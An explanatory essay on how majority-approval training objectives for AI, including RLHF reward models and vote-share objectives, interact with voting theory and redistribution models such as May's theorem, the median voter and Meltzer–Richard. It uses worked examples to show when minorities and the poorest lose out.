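# When training AI for majority approval disadvantages minorities and the poorest

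## What a majority-approval objective is and what counts as disadvantage

Training adjusts an AI system to do well on some score, which can be based on people's preferences. A majority-approval objective is a training goal that rewards an AI for outputs or policies that more people prefer to the alternative. A policy may be a rule for sharing out money or a way for a chatbot to answer a question. Some people will usually have preferred the alternative, and the training pushes the AI away from what they wanted. Whether that harms them, and the poorest people in particular, depends on how the training procedure counts votes and on what the losers would otherwise have had.

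### Three forms of the objective

The simplest majority-approval objective rewards a proposal for beating a rival with more than half the votes. A 51% win scores the same as a 90% win, so the AI gains nothing by winning over anyone beyond a bare majority.

A different version rewards expected vote share, which is the probability of voting for the proposal, averaged over all voters. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to divide money among four players so as to maximise the expected number of votes, then tested it in head-to-head majority elections.

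Maximising the expected vote share and maximising the chance of winning can favour different proposals. Suppose there are five voters. Proposal X is certain to get three votes and has no chance of getting the other two, so its expected share is 60% and it always wins. Proposal Y is certain to get two votes and has a 45% chance of getting each of the other three. Its expected share is 67%, but about one time in six all three vote no and it loses. An AI that maximises expected vote share picks Y, while one that maximises its chance of winning picks X. Maximising vote share gives minorities some protection, because a fifth vote counts as much as a third. But the protection is weak, because a probability cannot fall below zero. Once someone is nearly certain to vote no, treating that person still worse barely lowers the expected share.

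The version of this objective closest to everyday AI products appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People judge which of two answers is better, developers fit a reward model to the average of those comparisons, and the AI learns to score well on the reward model. If 60 out of 100 people prefer one answer, and the reward model has no information about who is judging, it will score that answer higher for everybody. Few of the people comparing answers would think of themselves as voting. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that where people's preferences about an AI system conflict, developers usually aggregate them implicitly or not at all.

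### The case for counting heads

The best-known formal argument for majority rule comes from May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. May considered a group choosing between two options and imposed four conditions on the rule that turns votes into a decision. In the modern wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, they are:

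- Universal domain: the rule yields a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: the rule treats all voters alike, so it makes no difference who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: the rule treats both options alike, so if every voter switched sides the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: extra support never hurts an option, and a single changed vote is enough to break a tie.

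Simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Under anonymity, only the number of votes on each side can matter. Suppose the numbers are equal and the rule still picks a winner. Swapping every vote leaves the numbers unchanged, so the result must stay the same, but under neutrality it must reverse. This is a contradiction, so equal numbers must produce a tie. By responsiveness, one more vote for either side then makes that side the winner, and further votes for it cannot change the result.

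Hansen's (2009) slides on the theorem, *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, pair each condition with a rule that violates only that condition. Counting one person's vote twice violates anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority for a change violates neutrality, because it favours the status quo. Requiring unanimity violates responsiveness. Anyone who wants to protect a minority through the voting rule therefore has to drop a condition that sounds fair.

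It is less clear how much this supports a majority-approval objective. The theorem covers only choices between two options. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected, in a passage that Hansen quotes, that with three or more options many methods satisfy May's conditions, including plurality voting. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an AI searching through thousands of possible policies until someone narrows the choice to two. The conditions also concern only the procedure, so they don't limit what the winners may take from the losers. Nor do the votes record intensity, meaning how strongly each person prefers one option to the other.

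A second argument, more practical and specific to AI, is that someone has to pick the training goal, and at present that is usually a researcher. *HCMD-zero* (2022), a paper on learning economic rules from human behaviour, criticises designers for often choosing the goal arbitrarily, without regard to what participants might prefer, and proposes "one person, one vote" instead. Koster and colleagues likewise present their method as relieving AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, of having to choose an objective for each domain. Bachmann and colleagues argue more broadly that a small number of decision-makers settle many of the consequential design choices in AI.

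This is a good reason to ask people what they want, but a weaker reason to count their answers by simple majority. Whoever runs the training still decides who votes and which options voters compare, and choosing majority rule over another rule is itself a choice of values. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that different groups' preferences may deserve different weights at different stages, and they want a democratic process to settle those weights too.

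### The old worry about majorities

Political writers worried about this long before AI. In *The Federalist 10* (November 1787), James Madison argued that a regular vote defeats a faction smaller than a majority, but lets a majority faction sacrifice the rights of everyone else. He thought unequal property was the most common source of faction and tax the greatest temptation, because every shilling that the larger party loads onto "the inferior number" stays in its own pockets. In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville wrote that losers in the United States of the 1830s put up with majority power because they all hoped to use it themselves one day. Some minorities elsewhere had no such hope, because joining the majority would have meant giving up the thing in dispute. Tocqueville did not think tyranny was frequent in America, but he saw "no sure barrier against it". In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill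 wrote that "the tyranny of the majority" was by then generally recognised as an evil. He warned that the people "may desire to oppress a part of their number", and that society needs precautions against this as much as against any other abuse of power.

Koster and colleagues concede that their method may inherit this tendency. They suggest adding terms to the training objective that protect minorities, much as laws do.

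### Three different complaints

People who object to majority rule often conflate losing a vote, losing nearly every vote, and ending up worse off than under some stated benchmark.

Losing a vote is a normal part of deciding anything jointly. When people want different options, any rule short of unanimity leaves somebody with one they did not want.

Losing nearly every vote is different from losing some of them. Suppose a town decides ten issues, each by 60% to 40%. If a new random 40% lose each time, a given resident can expect to lose four of the ten and has about one chance in 9,500 of losing them all. If instead the same 40% lose each time, two residents in five lose all ten. The total number of lost votes is the same in both cases, but in the second the town has a persistent minority, a group that loses on most issues. Madison argued that a large republic contains so many interests that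 a majority with a common motive to invade other people's rights is less likely to form. For an AI trained on one pool of judgements, the question is whether the people who disagree with the pool on one topic also disagree with it on the next.

Whether a group ends up worse off depends on outcomes rather than on how often it loses votes. One vote can be enough to take away somebody's savings, while a group that loses every vote on the colour of the buses might still be much better off for having buses. Calling a group worse off is meaningless without a benchmark, and three benchmarks recur in the literature on voting and redistribution.

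The no-policy baseline is what the group would have if nobody adopted any proposal. A group below this baseline has lost something through the collective decision, which makes this the most serious of the three kinds of disadvantage. It is also the hardest to establish in practice, because it requires working out what would have happened without the decision.

An equal split gives the group its per-head share of whatever there is to divide. This is a natural standard for a windfall, but it is more contestable when some people contributed more than others, or when the size of the total depends on how people expect it to be shared.

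The group's best available outcome is what it would get under the option that suits it best. Nearly everyone gets less than this sometimes, because groups with opposed interests cannot all have their favourite. The gap measures how much the group loses by not getting to choose the option itself, and is weak evidence of unfairness on its own.

### Five people and two policies

A majority vote can go against most other standards one might apply. For example, five people choose between policies A and B, which pay them as follows.

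| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Policy B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

Persons 1, 2 and 3 each gain 1 by choosing A, so A wins by three votes to two. B would win under an objective that maximised the total, and also under maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person does best.

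Persons 4 and 5 have lost a vote, but whether they are a persistent minority depends on how the group splits next time. Whether they are worse off depends on the benchmark. They get nothing under A, which leaves them where they were if nobody would have received anything without a policy. If everyone would have had 1, each of them is 1 worse off. Each also gets 1.8 less than an equal split of A's total would give them, and 2 less than they would get under B, their best available outcome.

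The majority chooses the option with the smaller total benefit because the stakes are unequal. Persons 4 and 5 would each lose 2 from A, while the others would each gain 1, but all five votes count equally. Majority rule maximises total benefit when everyone has the same amount at stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes vary, weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake maximises the total. With those weights, B wins by four to three. However, somebody then has to measure the stakes, and voters have an incentive to exaggerate them.

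Which option wins also depends on the form of the objective. If each of the five people makes one pairwise comparison, three favour A, and a reward model fitted to the results scores A higher. An objective based on expected vote share can favour B instead. Suppose people vote with some randomness, but more reliably when more is at stake, so that the probability of voting for A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is what the voter gains from A compared with B. Persons 1 to 3 then vote for A with probability 0.73, and persons 4 and 5 with probability 0.12. A's expected share is (3 × 0.73 + 2 × 0.12)/5, or about 49%, so an AI trained on vote share would propose B. If voters are 1.4 times as sensitive to the difference, A's share rises to just over 50%, and if they vote with certainty, it is 60%. This objective therefore gives some weight to how much each person stands to gain or lose, but only because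 votes are noisy, which seems an unreliable protection for a minority.

### Whether the poorest are in the majority

Whether the majority's choice is worse for the poorest depends on people's existing incomes, which the example has so far left out. Suppose persons 4 and 5 start with 1 and the others with 10. With the payments added, the five have 13, 13, 13, 1 and 1 under policy A, but would have had 12, 12, 12, 3 and 3 under B, so the majority has chosen the policy that is worse for the poorest. If persons 4 and 5 instead start with 10 and the others with 1, the payments and votes stay the same, but the totals are 4, 4, 4, 10 and 10 under A and 3, 3, 3, 12 and 12 under B. In that case the majority has chosen the policy that is better for the poorest.

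Much of the disagreement about majority rule and poverty arises because writers have different cases among these in mind. The classic warnings mostly concern minorities with wealth or status to lose. Madison listed an abolition of debts and an equal division of property among the "wicked" projects that a majority might pursue, and the group that Tocqueville described as unable ever to become a majority was an aristocracy. A reader concerned about the poorest might think some of those projects show majority rule working as it should. Koster and colleagues also treat the worse-off as the majority. They call the danger to minorities less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged in plausible income distributions.

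That is true if "disadvantaged" means everyone below the top. It is much less reassuring about the bottom tenth of a population, who can win a vote only when enough people above them want the same thing. People on middling incomes have a reason to vote with the poorest for a tax that pays for an equal transfer to everyone, but they have a reason not to if the majority can keep the transfer for itself.

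## How majority voting sets redistribution: the median voter and the Meltzer–Richard model

When a tax pays for an equal transfer to everyone, people on middle incomes may vote for it alongside the poorest, but they won't necessarily want as high a rate. Economists' standard method for working out which rate wins uses the median voter, the person with half the electorate on each side when voters are ordered by the policy they prefer. Under fairly narrow conditions, the median voter's preferred rate beats every alternative, and the poorest receive whatever transfer it funds.

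### Black's median voter theorem

The Scottish economist Duncan Black published the theorem in 1948. He imagined a committee choosing among motions that lie along a line, such as school-leaving ages, and looked for a motion that could beat every other in a two-way vote. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet winner.

A Condorcet winner exists if every voter has single-peaked preferences. This means each voter has one favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, someone whose ideal school-leaving age is 16 prefers 17 to 18 and 15 to 14, but could rank 15 and 17 in either order.

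Black's theorem is that when all preferences are single-peaked, the median voter's favourite wins. *Duncan Black* (Vlek, 2009), a set of slides on the original paper, gives a short proof. If an odd number of voters are lined up by their favourites, the middle favourite beats any lower option. The median voter prefers it, and so does everyone whose favourite is higher, because the lower option is further from their peak on the same side. Together they are more than half the committee. The same argument works in reverse against any higher option. With an even number of voters, the two middle favourites can tie, and the chair has to decide.

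Under majority voting, the middle favourite wins, however far the others are from it. Suppose five households vote on a monthly payment, and their favourite amounts are $10, $20, $30, $80 and $100. The winner is $30, and it would still be $30 if the last two households wanted $40 and $50, or $5,000 each. The households at either end can't change the result by caring more or by asking for something more extreme. Vlek notes that no voter or group can get a result they like better by voting against their real preferences.

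If voters' preferences are not single-peaked, there may be no option that beats every other in a majority vote. Suppose three voters choose between low, medium and high spending on schools. The first ranks them low, medium, high, and the second ranks them medium, high, low. The third would use a state school only if it were very good, so ranks them high, low, medium. Two voters prefer low to medium, two prefer medium to high, and two prefer high to low. Whichever option is chosen, a majority would prefer another. Black thought such failures "by no means exceptional".

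The theorem also applies only when candidates differ along a single dimension, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice*.

### From committee motions to income tax

A full income tax schedule sets a separate amount for every level of income, so people voting on one are choosing many numbers at once. For almost any schedule, someone can design another that takes more from a minority and makes everybody else better off. Many economists therefore limit the vote to a simpler family of taxes, as Berliant and Boyer explain in their survey *Politics and Income Taxes* (2022). The usual choice is a linear income tax, which takes the same share of everyone's earnings and pays out the revenue in equal amounts, called lump-sum transfers. Voters then choose only the tax rate, because the budget determines the transfer once the rate is set.

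In the simplest case, taxes don't affect what people earn. At tax rate t, someone with income y pays ty and receives t times the mean income. Everyone below the mean gains from any increase in t and wants a rate of 100%, while everyone above it wants no tax. A few very high incomes usually pull the mean above the median, so most voters are below the mean and vote to equalise incomes completely. Snyder (1985) calls this result, which goes back to the economist Duncan Foley, empirically implausible. But it is a useful starting point, because here the median voter and the poorest want the same tax rate.

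When people work less as taxes rise, those on different incomes want different tax rates. A rate of 100% would leave little or nothing to share out, so even the poorest want a lower one. *Individual welfare, majority voting, and the properties of a linear income tax* (Romer, 1975) works out restrictive conditions under which preferences over the rate remain single-peaked. The difficulty comes from people who stop working when the tax gets high enough. Such a person may lose from each increase while still working, but once they stop, they pay no tax and gain from any further increase that raises the transfer. Their preferences can therefore have one peak at a low rate and another at a high one.

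Roberts (1977), in *Voting over income tax schedules*, avoided this problem by assuming only that the ranking of people by income stays the same whatever the tax and transfer. If someone prefers a package with a higher tax and a bigger transfer to one with a lower tax and a smaller transfer, everyone poorer does too, and if someone prefers the low-tax package, so does everyone richer. For example, an extra percentage point of tax takes $200 from a person earning $20,000 and $1,000 from a person earning $100,000, but both get the same increase in the transfer. If that increase is worth the extra tax to the higher earner, it is also worth it to the lower earner.

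The voter with the median income is then decisive, even if some preferences have two peaks. In a vote between that voter's favourite tax rate and a higher one, the median voter and everyone richer reject the higher rate. If the alternative is lower, the median voter and everyone poorer reject it. Dhami and al-Nowaihi recount in *Fairness and Direct Democracy* (2006) that Joshua Gans and Michael Smart later proposed single crossing as another condition for establishing that a Condorcet winner exists, and showed that it is equivalent to Roberts's condition when the vote is about redistribution.

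### The Meltzer–Richard model

Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, used Roberts's result to explain why governments had grown so much. The voters in their model are selfish but well informed. They know that somebody has to pay for redistribution and that taxes lead people to work less.

In the model, people differ only in their productivity, x. Each has one unit of time to divide between work, n, and leisure, 1 − n, so a person's pre-tax income is y = xn. Nobody saves, and the government provides no public services.

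**Tax and transfer.** The government cannot see anyone's productivity, so it taxes earnings. It takes a share t of all earnings and pays everyone the same amount, r. What a person can consume is therefore

c = (1 − t)xn + r

Everyone pays the same tax rate and receives the same transfer, so low earners get back more than they pay and high earners get back less.

Each person takes the tax rate t and the transfer r as given and chooses how much to work. They work until the goods from a little more work are worth no more to them than the leisure they would give up. For people whose productivity is below some threshold, even the first hour isn't worth the lost leisure, so they don't work and live on r alone. A higher tax or a higher transfer raises the threshold, so more people stop working.

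The budget must balance and all the revenue goes on the transfer, so r = tȳ, where ȳ is mean income. Mean income depends on t and r, because both affect how much people work. Meltzer and Richard prove that only one transfer balances the budget at each tax rate if people want more leisure as they get richer. Choosing t therefore determines everything else in the economy, including how well off each person is.

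**The decisive voter.** The decisive voter is the one whose preferred policy wins under the voting rule in force. Under a dictatorship this is the dictator. When everyone votes and the majority wins, it is the voter with the median income. If this person's own income is y_d, the tax rate they like best satisfies

ȳ + t(dȳ/dt) − y_d = 0

Each term describes an effect of raising the tax slightly. If nobody changed their behaviour, the transfer would grow in proportion to mean income, ȳ. But people work less, mean income falls, and the second term, which is negative, is the revenue lost as a result. The last term is the extra tax that the decisive voter pays. This voter therefore wants the tax to rise until the extra transfer only just covers their extra tax. (Their own change in hours drops out, because someone who has already chosen the best hours neither gains nor loses from a tiny change.)

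**The effect of inequality.** Let m be the ratio of mean income to the decisive voter's income. Meltzer and Richard rearrange the condition into

t = (m − 1 + a) / (m − 1 + a + mb)

where a is the percentage change in mean income when the transfer rises by 1%, and b is the percentage change when the share of earnings that people keep rises by 1%. The value of a is negative, because a bigger transfer discourages work, and b is positive. If a and b are constant, t rises with m. The further the decisive voter falls behind the average, the more redistribution there is. Meltzer and Richard expect this to hold as long as a and b don't change much, though tests on real countries have given mixed results.

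A decisive voter who doesn't work wants the largest possible transfer, so they choose the tax rate that raises the most revenue, which is below 100%. A decisive voter who earns the mean income or more cannot gain from a linear tax, so they choose a rate of zero and the poorest get no transfer.

### A worked example

A simplified case, which is not in Meltzer and Richard's paper, shows how much the poorest might receive. In this case, each person's wellbeing is c − n²/2, where c is consumption and n²/2 is the burden of working n hours, and there is no upper limit on hours.

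A person with productivity x then works n = (1 − t)x hours and earns (1 − t)x² before tax. Let M be what mean income would be without any tax. A tax at rate t reduces everybody's earnings by the same proportion, so mean income becomes (1 − t)M and each person's income remains the same share, k, of the mean. The transfer is

r = t(1 − t)M

which is largest at a rate of 50%, where it equals M/4. The wellbeing of someone with income share k is

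M × [(1 − t)²k/2 + t(1 − t)]

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives 1 − 2t − (1 − t)k = 0, so this person's favourite rate is

t = (1 − k)/(2 − k)

if they earn less than the mean, and zero otherwise. Dhami and al-Nowaihi derive a more general formula that reduces to this one when voters are selfish and a 1% rise in take-home pay leads people to work 1% more.

Suppose that incomes are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.7. The median income is then e^(−0.7²/2), or about 0.78, times the mean. The median voter wants a tax of 0.22/1.22, or about 18%, and that rate wins. The table shows the results for people at several points in the distribution, with wellbeing measured in units of M. The first row is for a person who cannot earn anything, and such people are too rare in the example to affect the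 averages.

| Person | Income as share of mean | Favourite tax rate | Wellbeing with no tax | Wellbeing at the winning rate | Wellbeing at own favourite rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns nothing | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.147 | 0.250 |
| 10th percentile | 0.32 | 41% | 0.160 | 0.254 | 0.297 |
| Median | 0.78 | 18% | 0.391 | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| Mean earner | 1.00 | 0% | 0.500 | 0.484 | 0.500 |
| 90th percentile | 1.92 | 0% | 0.960 | 0.794 | 0.960 |

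A person who earns nothing gains compared with having no policy, going from zero to 0.147. Everyone with an income below about 90% of the mean, which is 58% of the population, also gains.

The poorest fall well short of their best available outcome. The person who earns nothing gets about 59% of the largest transfer that any tax could fund. The median voter has no reason to choose a higher tax, and at a rate of 50% would have wellbeing of only 0.348, less than with no tax. The person at the 10th percentile gets more of their possible gain, about 69%, because they have some earnings to lose from a higher tax.

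The person who earns nothing receives about 18% of mean income. An equal split is a poor benchmark for this amount because equalising incomes would take a 100% tax, at which nobody in the example would work and there would be nothing to split.

### How other objectives compare

In this example, whether the poorest should object to majority rule depends on what would replace it. The median voter chooses a tax rate of 18%. Maximin would set the rate at 50%. Maximising total wellbeing would set it at zero, because the example assumes a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and any tax discourages some worthwhile work. The poorest would therefore do better under majority rule than under maximising the total, but worse than under maximin. If an extra dollar mattered more to a poor person than to a rich one, which seems likely, maximising the total would also lead to some redistribution, possibly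 more than the median voter wants.

An objective based on expected vote share could give yet another answer, because noisy votes give some weight to how much each person has at stake. Berliant and Boyer note that in models of elections with noisy voting, competition between parties is traditionally like maximising a weighted sum of wellbeing, with more weight on groups whose votes are easier to swing. If the same gain in wellbeing shifts everyone's probability of voting yes by the same amount, the weights are equal, and the tax rate that wins the most votes in expectation in the worked example is zero. High earners are a minority with a lot to lose, so the weight on stakes that gives an outvoted minority some protection would here protect the rich at the expense of the poorest.

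Majority rule also leaves few people with the policy they wanted. In the example, half of voters would like a tax higher than 18%, and about 36% would like to abolish it. Meltzer and Richard write of their model that "at the voting equilibrium nearly everyone prefers a different outcome". They use this to explain how an overwhelming majority can criticise the tax level for years without it changing. The critics don't agree on a replacement, and any particular change would lose a vote. General dissatisfaction with a policy is therefore weak evidence that some group has lost out unfairly.

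### Who votes, and how poor the poor are

The decisive voter is the one with the median income among people who vote, which may be higher than the median income of the population. Meltzer and Richard attribute much of the growth of government to the gradual removal of wealth and income requirements for voting, which brought in poorer voters and moved the decisive voter down the income distribution. They think the growing number of pensioners had a similar effect, since people who no longer earn wages have little to lose from a tax on wages.

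Small changes in who votes can greatly reduce redistribution. In the lognormal example, if the poorest 10% of people do not vote, the decisive voter is at the 55th percentile, the winning tax falls from 18% to about 13%, and the transfer shrinks by about a quarter. If the poorest 27% do not vote, the decisive voter earns the mean and redistribution stops. The nonvoters would not have been decisive themselves, but they lose some or all of the transfer because their absence makes someone richer decisive. The same would apply to a majority-approval objective trained on the votes of people better off than those the policy was for.

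The poorest people's incomes affect the result only through the mean. The decisive voter cares about the mean because it determines how much revenue a tax can raise, but doesn't care how far anyone else's income is from it. We can see this by applying the formula from the worked example to five people.

| Incomes with no tax | Mean | Median as share of mean | Winning tax rate | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
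| 2, 4, 6, 8, 20 | 8 | 0.75 | 20% | 1.28 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 30 | 10 | 0.60 | 29% | 2.04 |
| 0, 1, 6, 8, 20 | 7 | 0.86 | 12.5% | 0.77 |

When the richest person gets richer, as in the second row, there is more to redistribute and the tax goes up. When the two poorest people get poorer, as in the third row, there is less to redistribute, and the median voter is closer to the mean and so wants a lower tax. The transfer falls by 40%, even though the poorest people now need it more. Inequality rises in both cases, but redistribution increases only when the change is at the top. Dhami and al-Nowaihi prove that with selfish voters and the kind of preferences used here, a fall in the earning power of anyone below the median lowers the winning tax rate.

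In the Meltzer–Richard model, the poorest gain from majority rule because their interests partly match the median voter's, and nothing makes the transfer respond to their need. This seems the model's most worrying feature for anyone concerned about the poorest.

The result is much less bleak if voters are not entirely selfish. Dhami and al-Nowaihi also consider voters who dislike being worse off than others and, less strongly, dislike being better off. They show that a median voter of this kind is still decisive under reasonable conditions and always picks a higher tax than a selfish one would. If these dislikes are strong enough, the tax also rises when the poor get poorer. For example, if the median voter in the table puts a weight of 1 on being behind others and 0.6 on being ahead of them, the winning tax is about 46% with the original incomes and rises to 49% when the two poorest people's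 incomes fall to 0 and 1. The transfer still shrinks because the economy is smaller, but by 12% instead of 40%. Dhami and al-Nowaihi add that social spending in the United States tends to rise as a share of the economy in recessions, which fits voters like these better than selfish ones.

How reassuring this is depends on why people vote as they do. The higher tax helps the poorest, but much of the increase comes from the median voter's dislike of having less than the rich. In the example with the original incomes, concern about having more than others accounts for less than a fifth of the two feelings' combined effect. Voters who resented the rich but cared nothing for the poor would still set a fairly high tax.

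### Why the poorest share in the transfer

The poorest gain in these models because the rules of the vote tie their payment to the median voter's, not because the median voter sets out to help them. Under a linear tax, voters can take money from high earners only by paying everyone the same transfer. In the lognormal example, the median voter would presumably rather keep the share that goes to poorer people, but can't vote for that. If voters can use targeted transfers, which go to some groups and not to others, the poorest person's payment is no longer tied to the median voter's.

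Something similar can happen without explicit targeting if the tax doesn't have to be linear. Berliant and Boyer describe work by the economists Craig Brett and John Weymark on elections in which each candidate is a citizen who, if elected, will impose the tax schedule that suits them best. The median voter's preferred schedule has two different parts, with a transitional stretch between them. Above the median income, it matches the maximin schedule, which taxes high earners heavily to benefit those at the bottom. Below the median, it matches the schedule that would be best for the most productive person in the economy.

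This schedule might not win an open vote. Berliant and Boyer report the criticism that a majority might prefer another schedule that is nobody's favourite but is better for both the rich and the poor. The rich and the poor would then vote together against the middle. With a linear tax, Roberts's ordering of voters by income rules out such a winning coalition, because if one voter prefers the higher of two taxes, every poorer voter does too.

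## When a majority can leave the poorest out

If voters can set a separate payment for each group, instead of one equal transfer, their preferences no longer follow the order of their incomes. Any groups that together hold more than half the votes can share the money and leave everyone else with nothing.

### Dividing a fixed sum

Suppose three groups of equal size (the poor, the middle and the rich) vote on how to divide $90, and each group votes for whichever proposal gives it more. Any two groups can outvote the third. In the table, each proposal beats the one above it.

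| Proposal | Poor | Middle | Rich | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First | 45 | 45 | 0 | Poor and middle |
| Second | 0 | 50 | 40 | Middle and rich |
| Third | 20 | 0 | 70 | Poor and rich |
| Fourth | 30 | 30 | 30 | Poor and middle |

The fourth proposal is the equal split that the groups started with, so the voting could repeat forever. Under any division, at least one group gets something, and a proposal to take it and share it between the other two groups will win both their votes. Lindbeck and Weibull (1987), in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, give a more extreme version for larger electorates. A proposal that takes a little from one voter and shares it among all the others wins every vote but one, whatever the starting point. A large majority for changing how money is shared out is therefore weak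 evidence that the change is fair.

Bellani and Ursprung (2016), in *The Political Economy of Redistribution Policy*, treat majority voting on redistribution as generally having no stable outcome unless some further rule limits the options. The equal transfer is one such rule. Even without one, the outcome may be less arbitrary than the cycle suggests. One standard test discards a division y if some other division x beats it and everything that beats x also beats y. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2003), in *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems*, show that this test and a related one can exclude many divisions, and sometimes leave quite a precise prediction.

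Which group ends up with nothing in this game depends on who makes the proposals and when the voting stops. The groups' needs and previous incomes don't affect any of the votes, so the game doesn't single out the poor.

### Who sets the agenda

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that someone who controls the order of proposals can use such cycles to reach any outcome, if voters think only about the current vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) found that looking ahead doesn't protect voters if the agenda setter can choose each proposal after seeing the previous result.

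A simpler example than theirs shows why. A chair with no vote can keep any money the voters don't get. Three voters start with $30 each, and there are three rounds.

| | Chair | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| After round 1 | 28 | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 57 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| After round 3 | 87 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In each round two voters gain $1 and the other loses everything, so shortsighted voters pass all three proposals. Farsighted voters foresee the outcome, but voters 2 and 3 still approve the first proposal. If they reject it, the chair has two rounds left to use the same tactic, and they end up with $0 and $1 instead of $1 and $2. All three voters would be better off rejecting every proposal, but in the last round two of them gain by accepting, and nobody can commit to refusing.

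Ali and colleagues prove that in problems of this kind, three rounds are always enough for the agenda setter to get their favourite outcome under simple majority rule. A higher voting threshold may require more rounds, but the agenda setter still gets that outcome unless someone has a veto. The agenda setter has much less power when proposals differ along a single dimension, such as a tax rate. If the current rate is between the agenda setter's favourite and the median voter's, no change can please both the agenda setter and a majority. Adding targeted payments to the vote removes this limit. Ali and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which the agenda setter is severely limited when there is no deadline and the question can be reopened indefinitely.

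Voters can also gain very little from being in the winning majority. With foresight, voters 2 and 3 support every proposal and finish with $3 between them. By the last round their votes are the cheapest to buy, because someone with nothing will vote for a proposal that gives them $1. The poorest might well be part of a majority and gain just as little.

Laboratory experiments show a milder version of the same pattern. In the game that economists use most, a randomly chosen player proposes a division, and if most players reject it, the next proposer is also chosen at random. With three patient players, theory predicts that the proposer keeps two thirds, offers one third to one partner and gives nothing to the other. The partner accepts because waiting would also get them one third on average. Baranski and Morton (2025) analysed all the majority-rule experiments on this game up to 2018. Bare-majority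 coalitions were the most common outcome, proposers demanded more than others, and most groups agreed without delay. The players had a fair chance of becoming the proposer, which the poorest people in a country rarely have.

### Director's law

Stigler (1970), in *Director's Law of Public Income Redistribution*, argued that the middle classes tend to come out ahead in real democracies. He credited the economist Aaron Director with observing that public spending mainly benefits the middle classes, while the poor and the rich bear a considerable part of the taxes that pay for it. A review of the idea, *Aaron Director's Law of Public Income Redistribution*, presents it as an explanation of why governments seldom take a great deal from the rich, even though the poor and the middle classes together have more than enough votes to make that happen.

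The rich may prevent this by making people in the middle a better offer. Take the five people with incomes of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, and suppose taxes don't affect how much they work. If a majority voted to equalise incomes, everyone would have 8. The richest person can instead offer to raise the third and fourth people to 9 each, which costs 4. Incomes are then 2, 4, 9, 9 and 16. Three of the five prefer this to equality, and the two poorest gain nothing.

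Bellani and Ursprung describe earlier work by Breyer and Ursprung in which a surtax on high incomes pays for such a deal. Cash transfers to people on middle incomes are unusual, but the rich can win them over with extra public services instead. The result shows only that the rich can afford to buy off the middle. They may not always succeed, because in the example the two poorest people could make the middle a counter-offer.

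Director's law is therefore only one possible outcome among several. *Still a Director's Law?*, another survey, argues that the median voter model behind Stigler's account fits modern representative democracies only under strong and unrealistic assumptions, and that other patterns are equally plausible. Scervini, in *Political economy of Director's law*, points out that the law concerns public services rather than cash, and that several recent studies have found that these services reduce inequality. They could do so even if the middle classes used them most, as long as the rich paid for most of them.

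### Ends against the middle

The poor and the rich can also vote together. *Ends against the middle* (Epple and Romano, 1996) considers a public service, such as schooling, that people can replace with a private one. Voters choose its quality by majority vote, and taxes pay for it. The rich buy the private service, so they want the government to spend little. Among everyone else, people with higher incomes may want better schools even though they would pay more of the tax, while the poorest would rather spend the money on other things.

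Suppose the richest 20 of 100 households use private schools. If desired spending on public schools rises with income among the other 80, the decisive household is about thirtieth from the bottom. The 30 poorest and the 20 richest oppose any increase in spending, and the 50 in between oppose any cut. Spending is then lower than the median-income household would like. If desired spending falls with income instead, the poor want the most and the rich the least, so the median-income household is decisive as usual.

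Bellani and Ursprung consider this kind of outcome compatible with Director's law, since the middle uses a service that the rich help pay for and don't use. The poor pay for better schools than they would have chosen, but they don't clearly lose, because their votes help hold spending down and they may still get more from the schools than they pay in tax.

In *Public Provision of Private Goods* (Epple and Romano, 1996), people can top up the public service instead of having to leave it. A majority then prefers a mixture of public and private provision to either one alone. This seems better for the poorest, because richer people who still use the basic service have a reason to vote for it.

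### Why targeted programmes attract votes

General transfers are an expensive way to win an election. If a party promises $100 to everyone, much of the money goes to people who would have supported it anyway or never would. Huber and Ting (2013), in *Redistribution, Pork, and Elections*, model parties that compete across several districts and then bargain in a legislature over redistribution and local spending. They argue that targeted programmes attract votes more efficiently than redistributive transfers. This could explain why some poor people vote for a party that favours low taxes, since local projects may be worth more to them than the transfer they give up.

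Some of that spending may reach poor districts, but a party has little reason to direct it where need is greatest. In the United States, members of Congress have used earmarks to send federal money to particular projects. In *Assessing the Allocation of Pork*, Engstrom and Vanberg (2010) matched earmarks to the members who sponsored them and found that majority-party members did considerably better than comparable minority-party members.

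### When votes are uncertain

The divide-a-sum game assumes that people always vote for whoever pays them more. In practice they also care about ideology, religion and the candidates' characters, and politicians can only guess how much. Lindbeck and Weibull show that enough of this uncertainty can end the cycles, because a slightly better offer then makes each member of a group slightly more likely to vote for it, rather than winning over the whole group at once.

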